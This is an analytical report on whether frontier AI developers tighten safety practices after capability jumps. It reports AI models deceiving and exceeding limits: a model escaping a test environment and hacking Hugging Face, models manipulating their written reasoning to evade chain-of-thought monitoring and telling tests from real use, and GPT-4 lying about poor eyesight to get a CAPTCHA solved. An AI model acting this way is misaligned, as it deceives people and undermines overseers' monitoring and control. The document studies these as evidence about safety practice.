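# Have Frontier AI Developers Tightened Safety Practices After Capability Jumps?

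## What the question asks and how it can be tested

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI does not yet feel powerful to the people working on it "because of its mistakes". He predicted that at some point it "will start to feel powerful", and that all AI companies will then become "much more paranoid" about safety. He treated this as a prediction that events could confirm or refute, saying, "We'll see if I'm right."

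Frontier developers are firms that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If Sutskever is right that developers will become careful on their own as the danger becomes visible, lax practice today may be temporary. Otherwise, someone else has to make sure precautions are taken, probably before the most dangerous systems exist.

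Sutskever argued that people struggle to imagine future AI. He compared thinking about it to a conversation about being old and frail, which people can have before soon returning to a present in which they are neither. In his view, developers therefore base their precautions on the flawed systems they have now. He had come to favour releasing AI in steps for the same reason, since people respond to what they can see. In the same answer, he also predicted that fierce competitors would start to collaborate on safety and that governments and the public would want to act. These forecasts make his main one harder to test. If governments step in just as companies become more careful, an observer will struggle to tell whether the companies acted out of fear or under pressure.

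### From capability to perception to practice

The prediction is that a capability jump leads a developer to see its system as powerful, and that this perception changes its safety practice. A capability jump is a new model, or group of models, that can do markedly more than its predecessors in a way its developer recognises. Safety practice covers everything a developer does to limit harm. The prediction can fail if a jump doesn't alarm the people in charge, or if it alarms them but they don't change what they do.

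Perception is the hardest part to observe, because outsiders mostly know it through public statements. There were many of these by the autumn of 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that internal results pointed towards AI that drives its own development, and that this "calls for extreme caution". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, Ma (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive as expecting the capabilities of its systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. Such statements deserve some scepticism, because a warning about a product's power also advertises the product.

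People within a company can also judge the risks differently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Sutskever's forecast requires decision-makers to be alarmed, and alarm among researchers is weaker evidence of that.

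It is also hard to say when a developer first perceived a capability jump. Pachocki dates his own perception to mid-2023, when early results on reasoning models (models that work through a problem in written steps before they answer) convinced him that he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. That work led to one precaution, which was that OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its first such model from users, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the model to make its reasoning look good. The much broader restrictions on training came three years later. OpenAI looks either quick or slow to react, depending on which date an observer picks.

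Sutskever tied the change in behaviour to how AI feels to the people building it, so once a developer's own leaders describe their models as alarming, it is fair to ask what the developer did next. Someone could defend the prediction against contrary evidence by saying that the moment has not come yet, since Sutskever gave 5 to 20 years for an AI that learns as well as a human and thought that current methods would improve for a while and "then peter out". But he did not tie the change in behaviour to the arrival of that particular system.

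### The basic concepts

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will judge and handle catastrophic risks from its models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It found that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

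Frameworks typically rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. The level of ability that triggers the precaution is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

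A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually published at launch. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters the developer has built around it, so protecting the weights from theft is a separate task from stopping customers from misusing the service.

### Five kinds of practice

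"More paranoid" could describe many things a company does, and a company can become stricter in one while it relaxes another.

| Kind of practice | What it covers | A sign of tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Whether, when and to whom a developer offers a model | A staged release, which begins with a few users or a limited version, or a withheld model, which the public does not get |
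| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and access limits that stop misuse or harmful action by the model | Attackers need more effort to get past them |
| Security | Protection of model weights and of the computers on which models run | Stronger isolation, narrower access |
| Conduct of training and internal use | How a developer trains models and uses them in its own work | Paused training runs, closer monitoring of AI agents inside the company |
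| Written commitments | Safety frameworks and other promises | Firmer duties, checks by outsiders |

Release and internal use are the two practices most likely to diverge. According to Mills, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated whether to stop offering future frontier models to the public and use them only within the company, which is called internal deployment. The company could still use such a model, perhaps to design its successor, and fewer outsiders could examine it, even though withholding it would look extremely cautious from outside. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

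The reverse can happen too. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the coming release of Astra, a model it had just placed at the Critical threshold. Over the preceding weeks, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and put its training under stricter controls. The company was slowing down while also preparing to ship its most dangerous model so far, and someone who looked at only the training or only the release would have missed one of these facts.

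### Three traps

A developer can change what it says about safety without changing what it does. Pachocki called for extreme caution on September 6, 2026, but wrote in the same essay that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In a reply also titled *An Alien Mind*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the warning but observed that "it's not like OpenAI is trying to steer away" from self-improvement. Fortune (2026) discussed the essay alongside another OpenAI post, in which the company reported that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. OpenAI added that people still set the research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took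 agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

A strong warning is weak evidence of how much a developer has changed its practices. Pachocki's essay had some substance. OpenAI had paused some training that summer, and he denied that speeding up was the right choice for the field as a whole and wanted shared limits that would bind every developer. But nine days before he published the essay, OpenAI had restarted the large training run it had been holding back.

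Precautions can also increase but not keep pace with the danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a large expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring in August 2026. In this method, a developer checks the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer or an action. Three weeks later, Pachocki reported that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing" because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any reasoning down. Testing has a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release.

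A model can refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still increase the expected harm if the help it does give is more useful to attackers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold drop. But if Astra's help is more than five times as useful to an attacker, the expected harm from the same number of attempts has gone up. Other layers, such as filters and account checks, catch some of what the model lets through, so the real calculation is more complicated. Nobody has a good measure of how useful a model's help is to attackers. The people who spoke to Mills believed that the gap between what models can do and what humans can control was widening, and *Why are the people building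 the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported the same worry among researchers, but these are informed opinions rather than measurements.

Finally, a capability jump may not be the cause of a precaution that follows it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) linked OpenAI's two-week training pause to that accident, whereas OpenAI cited both the accident and early findings about Astra, a model that had no part in the hack. Political pressure may also have played a part. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own framework required it to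 slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. On that reading, OpenAI was keeping a 2023 promise rather than responding to a new fear, though a company without such fear might have found a way around the promise.

Company growth is a rival explanation that is easy to overlook. A developer that doubles its staff will probably employ more safety researchers, whatever it thinks of its latest model. The share of resources devoted to safety is therefore better evidence of tightened practices than the total. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and growth alone would not produce that ratio.

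### What would count as an answer

Five models serve as test cases: OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) and GPT-4 (March 2023), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), and OpenAI's Astra (August 2026). Sutskever already knew how developers had handled the first three when he spoke in November 2025, so those models can only show whether his mechanism fits the past. Claude Mythos Preview and Astra came later, so they can test it as a forecast.

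A company's statement is good evidence of what the company said, but showing that its practice changed requires more, such as a product that customers could not buy, findings by outside testers, or accounts from staff who had no reason to flatter their employer. Press coverage is not always independent confirmation. Axios got the news of Astra's slowdown from OpenAI, and Fortune's report of the pause also relies on what OpenAI said. Admissions that embarrass a company are stronger evidence. When OpenAI described its wider monitoring, it conceded that the old system had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools, and it had little to gain by inventing that.

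The cause of a safety measure is easier to identify when the measure has a date and a narrow target. Right after the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI responded to it by stopping its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. On August 7, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which looks like a response to capability.

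The prediction would gain support if developers tightened several kinds of practice soon after they recognised a jump, made real sacrifices to do so, and chose measures that fit the danger they had found. The support would be stronger if they kept those measures after a rival's equally capable model arrived, and if companies that had suffered no accident and faced no new law also tightened their practices. A "paranoid" developer should also act before it has proof. OpenAI did so with Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. More than three weeks later, it concluded that the model had.

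It would count against the prediction if developers announced alarming capabilities and carried on as before, or acted only after accidents and legal threats. It would be worse if a developer weakened its promises just before they would have constrained it, because that would suggest that as AI feels more powerful, the sacrifices caution requires grow faster than developers' willingness to make them. If precautions grew but fell behind the danger, Sutskever would be right about the direction of change, but the public would be little safer. The hardest condition to meet is that "all" developers change. The five test points come from two companies, and however careful those two become, the prediction fails as stated if other developers reach the same capabilities and do not change.

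## The view that more powerful AI makes developers careful

Before Sutskever, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also expected developers to grow more careful as their systems improved. He published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on February 24, 2023, less than three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that as OpenAI's systems came closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans", the company was "becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models". OpenAI would keep releasing models in steps and learning from how people used them, but it would "significantly change" that plan if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

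Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a more general argument in 2019 as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In *AN 80*, an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that he was optimistic mainly because "we will see problems in advance, and we will solve them", since nobody wants to build AI that works against its makers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even if the people then worried about long-term risks did nothing more. In December 2025, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he still expected developers to see many of the problems early and deal with them.

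Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to turn this expectation into a procedure. He explained if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He now helps design Anthropic's safety framework, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile. Karnofsky does not think developers will become careful automatically. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he rated how well humanity is handling AI, on a scale of 0 to 10, as "Probably pretty close to a 0."

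### Four reasons to expect care, and their weak points

The simplest reason for developers to be careful is self-interest. Shah pointed out that human extinction would be as bad for the people who build AI as for everyone else. He rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side gains from being able to hurt the other, because an AI catastrophe would also harm whoever caused it.

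This argument covers only the worst outcomes. When criminals use a model to hack a hospital, the hospital bears most of the damage and the developer keeps its revenue. Even for the worst outcomes, a company may decide that stopping is pointless if it expects a rival to carry on. When interviewers raised competition with Shah, he replied that AI development has no finishing line at which one side wins for good, so no prize would justify ignoring safety. He admitted that he would be "a bit worried" if the United States and China came to believe that whoever built AGI first would win everything. Developers' incentives depend on what they believe, and Altman's 2023 post listed as dangers both AI that escapes control and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. A developer who fears both has reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

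Another reason is that dangers become easier to see as AI becomes more capable. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. He also expected researchers to fix the underlying faults instead of patching the symptoms. His example was fairness. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example therefore shows that visible faults attract research, but it gives little reason to expect companies to hold back a product.

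Visible faults may also fail to convince anyone. The Astral Codex Ten essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the company to an oil firm that promises to act on climate change later, but might wait for "some final apocalyptic proof" that never arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* described warning signs that someone might have chosen in 2020 as grounds for a pause, including behaviour that looks deceptive, and argued that AI models have since shown or nearly shown all of them.

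Shah answers that the examples of scheming he has examined mostly don't resemble a competent AI with an ambitious goal of its own. In some of them, the model seems to be playing a villain from science fiction. He may well be right about each case, but if every warning sign has a plausible innocent explanation, developers can develop much more powerful AI without becoming alarmed. Shah also concedes that an AI might behave well until it has enough power to succeed. His optimism depends heavily on gradual progress. In 2019 he said he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week.

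Pressure from staff and customers could also make developers careful. Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before he joined, and that it did not have to fund one. OpenAI's history is less encouraging. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recounts that Jan Leike, who led a team on long-term AI risks with Sutskever, left in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen sources said that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of its computing power it had promised. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that nearly half the staff who once worked on such risks had left. Leike moved to Anthropic, and staff who leave can still influence the industry, but they no longer have a say in what their old employer releases.

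Customers want models that do what they ask, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix some kinds of misbehaviour. But customers have less reason to care about harm to strangers, and Altman expected OpenAI to be more cautious than many users would like.

Developers who do care about safety may still be slow to improve it. According to Shah, a model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly interfere with the others. Companies can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, and he advises outsiders to think of them as "apathetic" rather than hostile. The filters around a model are easier to adjust than the model itself, but they can't solve every problem.

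Finally, developers can fit their rules to systems that exist. Shah gave an example of how rules written earlier can go wrong. Two or three years before the 2025 interview, some researchers wanted to add writing about AI safety to training data so that models could help with safety research. By 2025, he said, the prevailing opinion was closer to the opposite, because such texts might teach a model to act like a malicious AI or to evade the precautions against it. A company that had committed to the earlier advice would have done harm.

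If-then commitments are meant to avoid this problem without leaving everything until later. In Karnofsky's main example, a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer may then offer it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting that help. The developer must also secure the model's weights well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it can't do both, it should not deploy or even keep the model. People who think such a model is decades away can accept the rule, because until then it requires little more than testing. The rule also gives a company a deadline. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards and security. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*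 (2024), Karnofsky argued that an approach built on early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough.

A company that can revise its rules as it learns can also revise them when they become inconvenient. Shah doesn't think voluntary promises bind anyone. If a company wants to get out of one, he said, "it totally will just be able to do that", and he would rather have outside experts audit what companies actually do. Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism. He wrote that people should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building something better. He defended voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation, which he wanted to be stricter than the rules developers would choose for themselves,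 so the most careful form of the argument does not rely on developers' caution alone.

### GPT-2

The earliest test of this view is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019 as a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's fear that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. The company had built the model in four sizes. The larger versions wrote better, so OpenAI released the smallest first and used what it learned to decide about releasing the next.

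| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated edition |

During these nine months, four institutions studied GPT-2 under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell University examined how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and found that larger versions of the model brought diminishing returns. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model and how others could detect the results. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise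 the model's writing after it was retrained on specialised text.

OpenAI monitored online forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and this had declined by mid-May. Some people discussed spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign of anyone writing the code. It attributed the interest to press coverage of its own announcement. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the monitoring could miss skilled criminals and intelligence services, who do not plan in public. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

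The lack of visible misuse was one reason to release the full model. Another was that withholding it no longer achieved much, since students at Brown University had already published a model of similar size. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers.

Many academics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called the whole affair a publicity stunt. They had some reason to, because OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demonstration version while researchers could not get the full model. But the nine months of studies, many of them done long after the headlines, suggest that it was not a stunt. Clark (2024), who helped handle the episode at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly much later and with much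 better systems. They also mattered less than he had feared. The most disruptive use turned out to be low-grade text that people produced to make money, which OpenAI had not predicted.

Clark thought the team had made two mistakes. The first was imagining attackers as capable as OpenAI itself, when misuse spread once the technology became easy to use. The second was running too few experiments. For instance, OpenAI compared machine-written news with real news but never tested whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone. Clark also suspected that the slow release had encouraged others to build copies, if only to prove OpenAI wrong.

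The order of events fits Sutskever's mechanism. OpenAI recognised a jump, became alarmed and changed how it released the model, although no law or accident had forced it to. But OpenAI was reacting to systems it could only imagine, which Sutskever says people find hard, rather than to how powerful GPT-2 felt. Clark recalls that when he and his colleagues looked at GPT-2, "we saw all the successors to it" that they could build by making it larger. Caution also required little sacrifice, because OpenAI was not yet selling its models and had no customers waiting for this one.

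### GPT-3, LaMDA and GPT-4

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From June 2020, approved customers could send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get text back, which let the company watch for abuse and cut off anyone responsible. OpenAI said at launch that this would make it easier to respond to misuse, but also that sales would pay for research and that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model. The decision served both safety and profit, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have given up for safety. Solaiman and colleagues had warned a year earlier that an easy public interface for generating text could put misuse within reach of unskilled people. OpenAI then built such an interface, with controls, and admitted customers through a waiting list until November 2021.

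Controls on a hosted model work only while its weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Google was more restrictive. It presented LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 and kept it almost entirely inside the company. From August 2022, small groups could try narrow demonstrations in an app. That December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so the company had to move more conservatively. This is decent evidence that customers can make a developer careful, since Google held back a product without a regulator asking it to. But Google was protecting its reputation, and it stopped holding back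 during the hurried chatbot launches of 2022 and 2023. Clark disliked this kind of restraint. In a remark collected by the programmer Simon Willison in *4 items tagged "jackclark"*, Clark complained that the future was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups of people experimented with it.

OpenAI did much more testing before releasing GPT-4 to the public. It finished training the model in August 2022, spent more than six months on safety work, and released it on March 14, 2023. During that time, more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make the model do harm. One of them connected it to chemistry tools and had it look for purchasable compounds similar to a known drug. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire money or computers without human help, and found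 that they could not do so effectively. In one exercise, the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

OpenAI used the experts' findings to train the model to refuse more dangerous requests. By its own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests that the company's rules forbade. This is the best early evidence for the view, because OpenAI accepted an expensive delay and tested for specific dangers. But the testing had clear gaps. The Alignment Research Center did not test the final version and could not retrain the model for its tasks, which might have revealed more ability. Eight days after the release, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface". He was by then working for a competitor, but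 the limits of the testing support his claim.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

By early 2025, OpenAI had come to regard GPT-2 as an example of too much caution. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, developers could only practise for the leap, which meant treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and thought the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a blunter version of the passage, which calls the caution "disproportionate" and omits the word "initially" from the statement that OpenAI didn't release the model.

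Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, exactly as it now recommended. He said this approach had not depended on a belief in a sudden leap. He was most worried by the standard of proof he saw in the post, under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before you act. Nolan got no comment from OpenAI.

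Brundage's account of 2019 is better, since Solaiman and colleagues described the staged release at the time as a way to learn from smaller models. OpenAI is right that the harm did not appear. It also did not appear after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model, so the delay probably did not prevent much. But OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019. If a company delays ten models that each have a one in ten chance of causing serious harm, about nine of the delays will probably look unnecessary afterwards, but the policy may still be sensible.

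OpenAI seems to have drawn both lessons. Its testing improved a great deal, and its work on GPT-4 corrected the fault Clark identified of making too many claims with too few experiments behind them. In the 2025 post, OpenAI also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it allows for releasing dangerous models only to trusted users. But the company also became more willing to discount its original fear. In April 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

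OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives a later example of learning from use. A model for long tasks had misbehaved during limited use inside the company, in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. It saw the episode as further support for releasing models in steps. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had told Nolan that this method works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. By that standard, the method is less suited to capability jumps, where a new model differs greatly from the one before.

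## The view that competition overrides caution

People who doubt Sutskever's prediction accept that a capability jump can frighten a developer. They point out that it also makes a lead over rivals more valuable, and they expect that to influence the developer more than fear does. A model that does a day of a programmer's work earns far more than one that completes a line of code, so each month of delay costs its developer more. Rivals learn from the launch that such a model is possible and hurry to match it.

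Some of the best evidence that concern about AI isn't enough to slow developers comes from their own worried employees. In 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. The signatories' account deserves some caution because blaming competition also excuses their employers, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

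Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt the company's profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to push back. Governments may also put competition ahead of caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

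### The race model

The standard formal version of the argument is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds its AI first.

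Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins and have no reason to take fewer precautions, while if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

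In this model, teams cut corners because of enmity, the share of the prize they lose when somebody else wins. A larger prize by itself changes nothing, because a team that causes a disaster forfeits the prize too. The claim that capability jumps make races more dangerous therefore also assumes that more powerful AI leaves a smaller share for whoever comes second. That is plausible if the leader's AI can design even better AI and extend the lead, but Shah rejects the assumption when he says that AI development has no finishing line.

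Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. Suppose two teams have full enmity and know each other's capability, which is 1.5 for the leader and 1.1 for the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, it scores 0.9. The follower can beat that score by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Its chance of success would then be slightly less than 20%, which is better than the zero it gets if the leader wins. To rule this out, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. It then scores 1.1, which the follower can't beat even with no precautions. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the leader could have kept its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would have been 20%.

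That is the risk for one pair of teams. Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The first row shows most clearly why more teams are more dangerous. A team that lowers its safety from 100% to 99% raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has, but it adds one percentage point of disaster risk in every case where it would have won anyway. With two teams, it would have won half the time, so the gain and the loss cancel out and it has no reason to lower its safety. With five teams, it would have won only a fifth of the time, so the gain is larger than the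 loss, and teams keep cutting until their safety level reaches 0.4.

More knowledge usually increases the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak will gamble. Extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. For the five teams that know nothing, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

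Real developers are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, because each can judge roughly where its rivals stand from published test scores. If so, a capability jump that gives the leader a wide margin should let it be more careful, while one that brings a follower level with the leader should make both less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a related result in its title.

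### What the model leaves out

The teams in the model know the exact chance of disaster from the start, so nothing they see along the way can alarm them. The model therefore excludes the change of mind that Sutskever predicts and can't be evidence against it. It shows how much damage competition can do when developers fully understand the danger.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues also consists of one race with one winner. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds, in which a developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback of its own, and the risk grows each time it skips a precaution. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others will expose an unsafe developer, whose products then earn nothing. In both models, companies have selfish reasons for care that Armstrong and colleagues left out. A commenter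 in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested another reason, that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in the model hurts every team equally, while many real harms fall mostly on people outside the teams.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer, but the teams in their model never try to keep to an agreement. Two firms that want to slow down together probably each need to see that the other is doing so.

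In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race can also continue forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Sutskever's prediction could therefore hold even if firms are selfish, because racing may stop being worthwhile for them once they believe the risk is high. But they would have to recognise the risk before it is too late, and a company under commercial pressure has reasons to test less and to believe reassuring results.

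### Hurried launches and shorter tests

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers on February 7, 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The chatbot soon sent some testers threats and declarations of love, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations later that month. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, had defended the approach to Axios, saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public in March.

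Google clearly loosened its practice. Within months of a rival's success, it released the first version of Bard, built on LaMDA, a model it had been holding back. Microsoft's case is less clear, because Mehdi argued, as OpenAI does, for learning from public use, and Microsoft did react quickly to what it learned. Neither company seems to have thought it was handling something dangerous. Their launches show that competition can override concern for reputation, but that concern is weaker than the fear Sutskever has in mind.

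OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a better test, because the company had by then written rules for catastrophic risks. In a July article that the Sun Journal also carried, The Washington Post reported, based on three anonymous accounts, that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, the tests took just one week, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process." An OpenAI spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

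One week is far less than the six months or more that OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. However, staff were rushing through a new protocol that GPT-4 had never gone through. OpenAI had added a kind of test and then left too little time to do it well. The anonymous accounts suggest that OpenAI's practice fell behind its own rules more than that it collapsed.

The evidence of real decline is stronger for 2025. On April 11, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had only days to examine o3, a new reasoning model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless'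 AI push* quotes one tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Nineteen months later, Altman told a conference that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted".
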